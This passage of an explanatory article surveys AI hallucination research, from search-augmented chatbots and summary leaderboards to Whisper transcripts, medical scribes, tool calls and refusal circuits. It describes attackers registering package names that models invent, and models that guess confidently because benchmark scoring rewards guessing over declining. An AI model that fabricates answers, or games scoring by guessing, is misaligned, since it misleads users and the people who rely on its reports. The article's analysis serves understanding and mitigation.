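|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
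| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced hallucination in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. For questions about research and medical guidelines, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate by about two thirds. In programming, it halved the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking but didn't help Claude Opus 4.5.

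Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5's programming rate rose by about 20 answers out of 600. GPT-5.2-thinking's legal rate rose by 2 percentage points, but without search it had varied between 26% and 34% depending on how much reasoning Fan and colleagues allowed. So these results don't support Zoldi's worry that inserted documents do more harm than good, though they do show that search doesn't help everywhere.

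The rates without search are high partly because the models had to cite sources from memory. A true statement about a medical guideline counts as a hallucination if the model attributes it to the wrong document. Some of the improvement from search therefore comes from better citations for statements that may have been true anyway.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. Subtracting these from the total leaves the claims whose reference is correct but doesn't support them.

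| Model | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking without search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 without search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, search removed most of the wrong references but had almost no effect on false claims attached to correct references. With search, these made up nearly nine in ten of the remaining hallucinations. A user who only checks that the cited papers exist would miss these errors.

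In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model claimed that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced the test. The paper is real, but it requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

Fan and colleagues suggest that many of these errors arise because the models could find research papers but couldn't open the PDFs. A model may then have only the title and a short extract and fill in the rest. GPT-5.2-thinking retrieved research papers more often, while Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopaedic sources, which are ordinary web pages. This may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did better. A researcher might still prefer a citation to the original paper if the model has read it.

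In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The model's prompt includes the whole conversation, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from. In programming, hallucination rates fell in later answers, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. A user might first ask for a whole program and later ask how to fix one function.

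### Summarising a document

When a user pastes in a report and asks for a summary, any hallucination comes from how the model uses the text, because the system has no search step that could fail. Two well-known leaderboards measure this kind of hallucination, and companies with products in the field run both.

Vectara sells retrieval software and tools for detecting hallucinations. In late 2025, it replaced the 1,000 articles in its original hallucination test with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to medicine. The tested model has to summarise each article without making inferences or using outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles that the tested model declined to summarise.

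At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles and for complex ones, such as technical manuals.

Vectara doesn't explain why several of the strongest models did badly. Many of them reason before answering, and a model that draws conclusions from an article breaks the rule against inference even if its conclusions are correct. A model may also add a true fact from memory. These additions count as unsupported even if they are harmless or useful.

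The detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of faithful summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still have a measured hallucination rate of 2%, so small differences near the top of the leaderboard may mean little. Vectara has acknowledged the problem, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes the company's alternative, FaithJudge, in which a large model judges a summary using other summaries of the same article that people have already labelled. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that FaithJudge agrees with people much more closely than specialised detectors do. But *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested popular detectors on answers based on retrieved documents and found that the detectors still had ample room to improve.

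*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the other leaderboard, which comes from Google and has four tests. One of them, FACTS Grounding, requires models to write long answers based on a supplied document. The documents cover fields such as law, medicine and finance, and the tasks include answering questions and rewriting as well as summarizing. Other language models mark the answers. In the first version, Google DeepMind (2024) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and averaged their verdicts, so that no company's model was the only judge. The current version uses updated judges.

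Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on FACTS Grounding in late 2025, at 74%. GPT-5 scored about 70%, Gemini 3 Pro about 69%, and Claude Opus 4.5 62%. The other 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers weren't necessarily hallucinations. The first version of the test also failed answers that stuck to the document but didn't properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well with short, safe answers.

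### Can small models keep up when they have the document?

A small model stores fewer facts, so it should benefit more from being given them. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* made an early claim that small models could match large ones. Intel's Neural Chat, with 7 billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 2.8% on Vectara's original test, compared with 3% for GPT-4. On 1,000 articles, that is a difference of two summaries, which shows that the small model matched GPT-4 but not that it was better.

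In Google's tests, Cheng and colleagues scored the same models with a document, with web search and from memory, which allows a broader comparison. The table shows two pairs of models, each pair from one company. The companies don't publish the models' sizes, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the smaller and cheaper products in their pairs. The "wrong" columns show the share of all questions that a model neither answered correctly nor declined to answer.

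| Model | Document: acceptable | Search: right | Search: wrong | Memory: right | Memory: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% | 13.2% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 16.0% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% | 23.5% | 63.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 60.0% | 18.5% | 30.6% | 64.3% |

GPT-5 mini scored 40 points lower than GPT-5 when both answered from memory, but only 10 or 11 points lower when they had a document or a search tool. The gap between the two Gemini models shrank from 33 points to 4. A hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers therefore loses much less accuracy if the model can read the formulary.

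With search, both smaller models also gave fewer wrong answers than the larger ones, because they declined to answer more often. Even from memory, GPT-5 mini gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, because it declined two thirds of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely declined when answering from memory, and it was wrong 64% of the time. Without documents, a small model can be safer or much riskier than a large one, depending on how readily it guesses.

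Small models fall behind on some document tasks. GPT-5 mini's 11-point deficit on FACTS Grounding is substantial, and such a gap could grow if the answer required combining several passages. Newer models have also raised the top scores. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that by March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Google's search test with 85.6% and its memory test with 78.9%.

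### Why the rates differ so much

Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate was 13.6% on Vectara's summarization test. It answered about 22% of Google's from-memory questions wrongly, and its average hallucination rate on HalluHard without search was 62%. The figures differ mainly because the tests involve different tasks.

A model summarizing an article has all the facts it needs in the text and can leave out any sentence that is confusing. If it is asked for a particular boiling point or birthplace, it can't substitute another fact, so it must give the right one, decline or be wrong. When summarizing, a model therefore has the same freedom as the program in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, which can avoid errors by keeping to safe outputs.

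Cheng and colleagues also selected the questions for the two tests differently. They kept a memory question only if five other models had all failed to answer it correctly, and they dropped search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Someone who asked ordinary questions would see fewer errors. Because the questions differ, the difference between the search and memory columns in the table doesn't measure the effect of search alone.

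The rates also have different denominators. Vectara counts whole summaries, while HalluHard mostly counts individual claims. Magesh and colleagues report a share of answers, so their 17% to 33% can't be compared with HalluHard's 33% to 36% for general models with search, even though many of the legal questions are the same.

A hospital that buys a system based on its summary score could also be disappointed because neither Vectara nor FACTS Grounding tests whether the system finds the right document. Suppose the hospital's search finds the right formulary page for 90 of 100 questions, and the model answers correctly from 95% of those pages. The nurse gets about 85 right answers and 5 wrong ones. For the other 10 questions, the model has the wrong page or none. If it declines to answer all 10, about 5% of all responses are wrong. If it answers them from memory and gets half right, about 10%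 are wrong. A model that read the pages more accurately would not fix those extra errors.

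## Why do systems built for a single task still invent things?

A model that answers from a formulary can still fall back on what it learned in training. A speech recogniser should have less need to, because its only task is to turn a recording into text, and the recording contains all the information required. If hallucination came mainly from a system's generality, speech recognisers should hardly ever hallucinate.

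### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues used it in spring 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews in the United States. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran the recordings through Whisper twice, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said.

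Researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text in its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The rest of the transcript was often accurate. In one recording, the speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers looked for differences between two runs on the same recording, which misses any invention that is the same in both.

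The 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of these as harmful. Of all 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated video presenters or gave website addresses. Some transcripts fell into more than one group.

The researchers suspected that pauses partly caused the invented text. On average, 41% of a recording by a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. The rate of invention was also higher for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% compared with 1.2%. But among these speakers, recordings with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42% compared with 41%), so the interviews alone are modest evidence that silence causes invention.

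After OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, it still invented text for 12 of the 187 recordings. Five rival services, from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI, invented nothing on the same 187. That comparison favours the rivals, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper failed. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, a follow-up by the same team (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), makes a fairer comparison. The team ran 6,185 longer recordings through all six services in October 2023 and found 56 inventions by Whisper, at least 0.9% of recordings, and none by the others.

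### What a recogniser writes when nobody speaks

Whisper's encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers. Its decoder is a language model that writes the transcript one token at a time, using those numbers and the words it has already written. When someone speaks clearly, the numbers make one next word much more likely than the rest. But if the recording contains only a hum, they don't make any particular word much more likely, and the decoder's output depends mostly on which phrases were common in its training text.

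*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives this explanation and adds that Whisper has no token for silence. The decoder can leave a transcript empty only by ending it before writing a word, and it was trained far more on writing words than on ending immediately.

If a recording contains no speech, any words a transcription system produces are invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced text for 40.3% of 301,317 such recordings. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", a tenth were "thanks for watching", and others credited a subtitling website. The researchers trace such phrases to the video captions in Whisper's training data.

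The length of the recording also mattered. When the researchers cut or extended the same 200 sounds, Whisper invented text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. Whisper produced different phrases from the same sound at different lengths, so it was not simply mistaking a particular noise for a particular word.

A larger speech recogniser doesn't necessarily invent less text. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured hallucination rates on recordings without speech of 73% for the small version of Whisper and 87% for the largest, large-v3. They also found that the numbers produced by the encoder can be used to identify recordings likely to lead to invented text. By adjusting those numbers, they cut large-v3's rate to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy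 on real speech. Whisper's encoder therefore seems to provide much of the information needed to avoid inventing text, but the decoder doesn't use it well.

Recognisers with a different design also depend on a link between sound and text, and that link can fail. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two of these recognisers in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*. Bypassing the last block of the encoder changed the transcript of nearly every recording, while bypassing middle blocks had little effect. They present this as a condition that makes hallucination possible, rather than a full explanation of how it starts.

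### How often does this happen with real speech?

Most people use a recogniser on speech, so rates measured on silence and noise overstate how often it invents text in everyday use. Some of the lowest figures come from *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026), which tested six existing recognisers on standard collections of speech and found invented text in 0.007% to 1.8% of recordings. Rates were highest when speakers switched between languages.

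Hallucination rates rise when the recording is poor. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports consistently low rates for two speech models on one standard collection, but up to 20% on noisier phone calls. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recognisers on material that included court hearings, medical conversations and air traffic control. The more the recordings differed from a standard set of clear speech, the more the rate of invented text tended to rise, with a strong correlation of 0.91.

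Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven speech recognisers on 57,390 clips from company earnings calls for *HALAS*, a study of difficult speech. They picked out the 3,611 clips on which the recognisers disagreed most and had people mark every word that matched nothing in the sound. Depending on the recogniser, 21% to 44% of these clips contained invented text.

Those rates come from clips chosen for their difficulty. But even if the other 53,779 clips contained no inventions, the rate across the whole collection would still be 1.3% to 2.8%. Three of the seven recognisers come from Nvidia, so by 2026 the problem wasn't limited to OpenAI. The researchers counted single stray words such as "okay", which the earlier interview studies mostly ignored. Still, for six of the seven recognisers, a language model rated more than a quarter of the inventions as seriously changing the meaning.

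| Recordings | Recognisers | Recordings with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard collections of speech | Six existing models | 0.007%–1.8% |
| Interviews, 2023 | Whisper | 1.4% |
| Noisy phone calls | Two speech models | up to 20% |
| Earnings calls, hardest clips | Seven models | 21%–44% |
| Noise only | Four newer models | 25%–36% |
| Sounds without speech | Whisper large-v3 | 40%–90% |

The noise-only figures come from *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), whose own system had a rate of 4.5% on the same files. In the last row, the 40% is from the 2025 experiment and the 90% from Zolkepli. The 2025 experiment specified English as Whisper's input language and Zolkepli didn't, which may explain part of the gap. The studies also define invention differently, so the table is only a rough guide.

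### Teaching a recogniser to write nothing

One remedy is to restrict the recogniser's input by removing silence and noise first. Barański and colleagues took spoken sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after them. Whisper then produced stock phrases or endless repetitions for 21.3% of the recordings. When a separate program detected the speech and cut out everything else first, the rate fell to 0.2%.

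They also tried deleting known stock phrases from the finished transcript. This reduced the measured rate to zero, but only because the test counted the same phrases and repetitions that the method deletes. They had to leave "thank you" off the list, even though it was the most common invention, because people really do say it.

The alternative is to retrain the recogniser on recordings without speech, so that it learns to leave their transcripts empty. Zolkepli compared Whisper large-v3 with a version that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had fine-tuned on Malay speech and a large amount of noise.

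| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Malay version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote words over silence | 61.9% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words over music | 97.0% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words over other sounds | 89.9% | 9.3% |
| Correctly transcribed stock phrases that someone spoke | 69.8% | 41.1% |
| Word errors on clear English speech | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The Malay version invented much less, but it also missed more than half of the stock phrases that people really said. It had become less likely to write anything, whether or not anyone was speaking.

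Zolkepli addressed this by training on both noise with an empty transcript and artificial speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. He trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained on the spoken phrases. Adding these phrases reduced invention in 31 pairs and improved the transcription of real phrases in 32.

His best model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent recordings, or one in 42, and correctly transcribed 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of the real recordings without a voice. Those recordings were unusually hard because he had collected them from cases where a model in commercial use had failed. He also made the test phrases with the same kind of artificial speech as the training phrases, so the improvement may be smaller with human speakers.

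Companies that use Whisper to train other recognisers may pass the problem on. They typically transcribe a large collection of speech with Whisper, filter out the bad transcripts and train a new model on the rest. Zolkepli argues that the filter removes the examples that could have taught the new model when to write nothing.

### Translations and medical notes

A translation program has to write a fluent sentence in one language based on a sentence in another. If the source is garbled, or in a language that was rare in training, it may have little influence on the output, and the program can fall back on common phrases in the target language. The result can be a fluent sentence unrelated to the original, and a reader who doesn't know the source language has no easy way to notice.

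SeamlessM4T, which handles both transcription and translation, can produce a transcript completely unrelated to the recording. When Atwany and colleagues used it to transcribe an English recording of someone saying "it can't be done", it produced "I'm going to start with the first one", a sentence that would look just as natural in a translation.

Medical scribe tools record and transcribe a consultation, then add a second step in which a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. Mei and colleagues cite reporting that one such tool, Nabla, built on Whisper, had transcribed more than 7 million medical visits.

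Each step can introduce its own errors. In one of the interviews, a speaker described a viral illness and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". If a scribe summarized that transcript carefully, it would list antibiotics among the patient's medicines, which would match the transcript but be false about the patient. The language model could also leave out an allergy, or add something that isn't in the transcript, such as a normal heart examination, because notes for similar visits usually include one.

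Evaluators have to compare the note with the recording to measure these errors. Comparing it only with the transcript would catch the heart examination and the missing allergy but not the antibiotics. They also have to count omissions separately, because a tool that writes shorter notes can reduce its inventions by leaving more out.

### From free text to a form, a list and a copy

Speech recognisers, translators and scribes produce free text, so they can write any sentence. Some tasks allow a much tighter restriction. For example, the hospital's medicines assistant could have a single box for the maximum daily dose. Suppose a nurse again asks for a frail patient's paracetamol limit, which is 3 g instead of the usual 4 g.

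In free text, the assistant could give the wrong dose and cite a clinical trial that never took place to support it. If the box accepts only a number and a unit, the assistant can't cite the trial there. Software can enforce the format as the model writes. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the others so they add up to 100%.

This can also remove a useful warning. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to "I'm not sure", 30% to 4 g, 24% to 3 g and 6% to other doses. The form doesn't accept "I'm not sure", so the software removes it, and the probabilities rise to 50% for 4 g, 40% for 3 g and 10% for other doses. The model now always gives a dose, although "I'm not sure" was its most likely answer and it has received no new information. The hospital can avoid this by adding "not known" as an accepted value, but the model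 still has to choose it at the right time.

Next, the hospital could replace the number box with a list of approved doses. The assistant could then no longer enter 30 g, but it could still choose 4 g when the correct dose is 3 g. If the hospital added a new medicine and forgot to update the list, every listed dose might be wrong for that medicine.

The strictest option is to make the assistant copy its answer word for word from the formulary page. It then can't give a dose that doesn't appear there, and the software can highlight the line it came from. But the assistant can still copy the 4 g dose for most adults when the patient needs a different one. If the page reads "4 g a day, except in frail patients", it can copy the first half and leave out the exception. It will also copy any misprint in the text it uses.

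| Output allowed | No longer possible | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | An invented trial, drug or dose |
| A number and a unit | An invented explanation or source | Any dose, including 30 g |
| A choice from approved doses | A dose that isn't on the list | 4 g instead of 3 g |
| Words copied from the page | A dose that isn't on the page | The wrong line, a missing exception or a misprint |

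Each restriction removes the strangest-looking errors. The remaining errors are valid doses in the right format, so they are the hardest to notice. Copying from the source helps the reviewer most, because the highlighted line shows where to look. Copying doesn't work for translation, where almost every word of the output has to be new.

### Software packages that don't exist

Checking output against a list can be tested on a large scale with computer code. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. When a language model writes code, its output may include an instruction to install a package that doesn't exist.

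Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked whether the packages they named existed in the main Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models that anyone can download. The one downloadable model in Churilov's test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so that gap had closed.

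The models' ranking again depends on whether inventions are counted per mention or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented mentions, 5.0%, but the lowest share of responses containing one, 2.2%. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the requests, and those responses count toward the total for the second figure but not the first.

A false name can also come from the programmer's request. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models noticed misspelt versions of real names 86% of the time, but when a name was entirely made up, they wrote code for it 94% of the time. Sixteen of the 17 models wrote instructions for a nonexistent package called "dotenv-vault-lite". Testing the code wouldn't expose every invention, because in 43% of the hallucinated responses the code could run and the false claim was in a comment or explanation.

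A simple defence is a registry check, in which software looks up each package name before installing anything and rejects names that aren't registered. But a model can also recommend a real package that does the wrong thing, and the check will accept it.

The check also fails if an attacker registers the invented name first. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, so an attacker can ask models for code, collect the names they invent and publish harmful software under them. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one harmful package could reach users of several companies' models.

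So far, it seems rare for anyone to register a package under an invented name. About 1% of the invented names were registered as real packages within six months, and publishing a list of the names made no detectable difference. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had belonged to harmful packages, which the registries later removed. While those packages were online, checking that the names existed in the registry would not have caught them.

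A company can do better by allowing only packages that its own staff have examined. As with the hospital's list of approved doses, the model can still pick the wrong package from those allowed.

### Correctly formatted instructions to other software

Language models increasingly operate other programs by writing tool calls. A tool call names a function and fills in its values, such as the account and amount for a bank transfer, and another program carries it out. Software can reject a call that breaks the required format, but a correctly formatted call can still send money to the wrong account.

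In *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, Noël (2026) looked for errors of this kind, including invented function names and wrong values. In tests of 1,000 calls each, Llama 3.1 8B made errors in 21.7% of general calls and 61.3% of finance calls. Noël suggests that specialised vocabulary or complicated formats may have made finance harder. Limiting that model to finance would nearly triple its error rate, even though finance is the narrower field.

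By contrast, the much smaller Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an error rate of 20.0% in general cases and 17.4% in finance, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Noël tested only these two models on finance, too few to show that finance is harder for models in general. But the results do show that a narrower field isn't automatically easier, so a company has to test the model it plans to use on the calls it will actually make.

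Noël also proposes detecting bad calls from patterns inside the model. In the general test, one measurement caught 213 of Llama's 217 errors, but only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were wrong. It must therefore have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, and a person checking its flags would have to read all of those. Flagging every call would have caught all 217 errors, and 21.7% of the flags would have been correct. A combination of measurements did better on finance, where it caught 86% of the errors and 81% of its flags were correct.

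## What happens when a question falls outside what the model knows?

Registry checks and approved lists test what a model has already produced, but there are some questions the system shouldn't try to answer at all. OpenAI's table-and-calculator program declines anything it can't look up or calculate. A language model has no such table, so if the hospital trains its assistant only on its own medicines, it may be accurate on those and still give a dose for a medicine that wasn't in its training data. In Hron and colleagues' experiment, every model got at least half of the unseen facts wrong, even though its training data came from a single database.

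A narrow scope therefore protects users only if the model, or some other software, recognises when a question falls outside it.

### Questions that look as if they belong

Nurses may ask the hospital's assistant about things the hospital didn't intend it to cover. Suppose it handles only adult doses of medicines in the formulary, and answers from memory. The table lists four requests it should decline.

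| Request | Why it should decline | Clue in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A limerick about night shifts | Wrong task | Almost every word |
| The maximum dose of ibuprofen, for a six-year-old | It covers only adults | None, unless the nurse mentions the child's age |
| The dose of a medicine launched last month | The medicine isn't in its training data | An unfamiliar name |
| The paracetamol limit for frail patients, which the hospital lowered last month | Its training data has the old limit | None |

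A filter can easily block the limerick, which shares almost no vocabulary with questions about doses. The last two requests are harder to catch because they concern gaps in the assistant's knowledge of its own field. A filter might flag the new medicine because its name is missing from the training text, but many drug names share endings, so a new one can look like a variant of an old one.

If a drug's dose limit has been lowered since the model was trained, a question about it still resembles the training data. The model has seen the old limit many times and gives it a high probability, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. Lawyers face the same problem with overruled court decisions. The hospital can avoid it by supplying the current formulary page with the question, but training the model on more old text would only increase the probability it gives the old limit.

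Supplied documents can have gaps too. *RefusalBench* (2025) creates them by making small edits to documents. In one example, the price of a purchase becomes "an undisclosed sum", and the question is still how much it cost. In another, "a leading research university" replaces the university's name, and the question is which university it was. The system should decline to answer both questions, but a search program would probably still rank the edited text highly because it covers the same subject in almost the same words as the original.

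Other edits put a false assumption in the question. One question asks for the population of the Big Apple, "the capital of Brazil", and the document gives New York's population as 8.5 million. A system that declines to answer withholds a number in the document, but if it gives the number without comment, the user may still believe that New York is in Brazil. The most useful response corrects the mistake and then gives the number, so a test that counts only refusals would not capture it.

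### How a model recognises a name

A base model is trained to continue ordinary text, which gives it little reason to decline. For example, a sentence that begins with a person's name and "plays the sport of" nearly always goes on to name a sport. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, such a sentence about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, and the model completed it with "pickleball". When they asked it in a chat which sport he plays, its answer was that it couldn't find a record of him. Fine-tuning had trained the model to decline but had given it no information about Batkin.

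The researchers then traced the internal patterns behind the refusal. One group of patterns pushes the model towards declining and is active in almost any chat, which suggests that declining is the default. Unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other patterns that suppress it, and the model answers.

To test this, the researchers activated the recognition patterns while asking about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same patterns while asking about Jordan, the model sometimes produced words that suggested uncertainty instead of "basketball".

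The default can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image-recognition paper he didn't write. The recognition patterns were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

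The same problem arises with medicines, because a drug's name is usually much more familiar to the model than any one fact about it. If recognising "paracetamol" stops the model from refusing, it will give a number whether or not it has stored the right one. Domain fine-tuning could make this worse by making every name in the field familiar faster than it teaches the facts. That would fit the results for BioMistral and SaulLM, which gave explanations for more made-up terms than their parent model did, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

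*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found similar recognition patterns in other models, for the names of sports players, films, songs and cities. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal values into many simpler patterns. Depending on which pattern they strengthened, they could make a model decline questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

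The patterns found in a base model also controlled refusals in the chat model built from it. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reuse a kind of recognition the model had already learned from ordinary text. The patterns for unfamiliar names also disrupt the parts that normally carry facts about a name to the place where the model writes its answer.

Models' behaviour also generally fits this account. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that models as a group often declined to describe little-known names and almost never declined well-known ones. But some models produced a confident biography every time, even if it described the wrong person, so a company can't assume that the model it buys has a working default refusal.

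The account of Claude 3.5 Haiku is also incomplete. Activating the patterns for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be very strong to have any effect. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was detecting what it had stored or guessing from how familiar the name was, which would be much less reliable for a user.

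### When the push to decline comes too late

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examines what determines whether ten openly available models, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, answer or refuse a question. The researchers took each model's scores for possible next words just before its response began, and compared the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin a refusal, such as "unsure". The higher-scoring of the two correctly predicted whether the model would answer or refuse in 97.6% of cases.

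The questions came from three collections. The first has questions with no definitive answer, the second pairs questions with passages that appear to contain the answer but don't, and the third has multi-step questions with one of the necessary documents removed. Each collection also included answerable questions for comparison.

The scores helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When one of each was picked at random, the model leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But it still leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

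To find out why, the researchers looked for the components that most affected this choice and found a small group in every model, typically about 5% of all components. Those in earlier layers mostly pushed the model towards answering, and those in later layers pushed it towards declining, often too weakly. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B's final score was 3.25 higher for its best answering word than for its best declining word, which made the answering word about 26 times as likely.

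Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline by default until it recognises something, while in these ten models a tendency to answer develops first and a later correction has to overcome it. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's researchers traced a few questions about names in detail, whereas many questions in the other test probably contain no unfamiliar name, so a check based on recognising names would do little to stop an answer. In both accounts, a model can answer even when it contains a signal that it should decline.

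Even multiplying the effect of the components that favour declining by 1,000 barely reduced the number of unsupported answers. Strengthening the components that favour answering had a much larger effect, and a factor of ten almost eliminated needless refusals.

Reading the components worked better than amplifying them. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide from the components' values whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, with less than half as many needless refusals. It also worked on question sets it hadn't trained on. So some of the information needed to decline is present in the model but is lost before it writes its first word.

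### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Developers could in principle train models to use more of this information, but most tests give them little reason to. OpenAI compares the usual scoring to a multiple-choice exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know an answer should guess, because leaving it blank guarantees zero.

Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a higher score than one that declines, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of several versions will tend to keep one that guesses. Training that rewards only right answers has the same effect, because a guess is occasionally rewarded and declining never is.

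OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison shows how few correct answers guessing can add. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. It would still rank above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone.

A model should guess less often if it gets partial credit for saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns t, a number between 0 and 1. An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.8, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. Ordinary scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so t is 0 and every guess is worthwhile.

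A penalty for wrong answers has the same effect. If declining scores zero and a wrong answer loses k points, answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50%, and a nine-point penalty sets it at 90%. The model can apply the threshold only if the test's instructions state the scoring or the developer trained the model with the same scoring.

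OpenAI argues that adding a few tests of this kind won't be enough because hundreds of others still reward guessing, so it wants the main scoreboards to change. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, has partly done this in its Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking that combines several tests. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Among responses that aren't fully correct, that rate is the share that are something other than a wrong answer.

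Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 20. It earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.5 in total. If it instead guesses on the 20 it declined and gets half right, its accuracy rises to 70%, which earns 7 points. But every response that isn't correct is now a hallucination, so it earns nothing for avoiding hallucination and its total falls to 7.

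This index discourages guessing, but it can also lower the score of a model that has learned more. If the model answered all 20 correctly, its total would still fall to 8, because only the 20 wrong answers would be left in the denominator.

### The models that know the most

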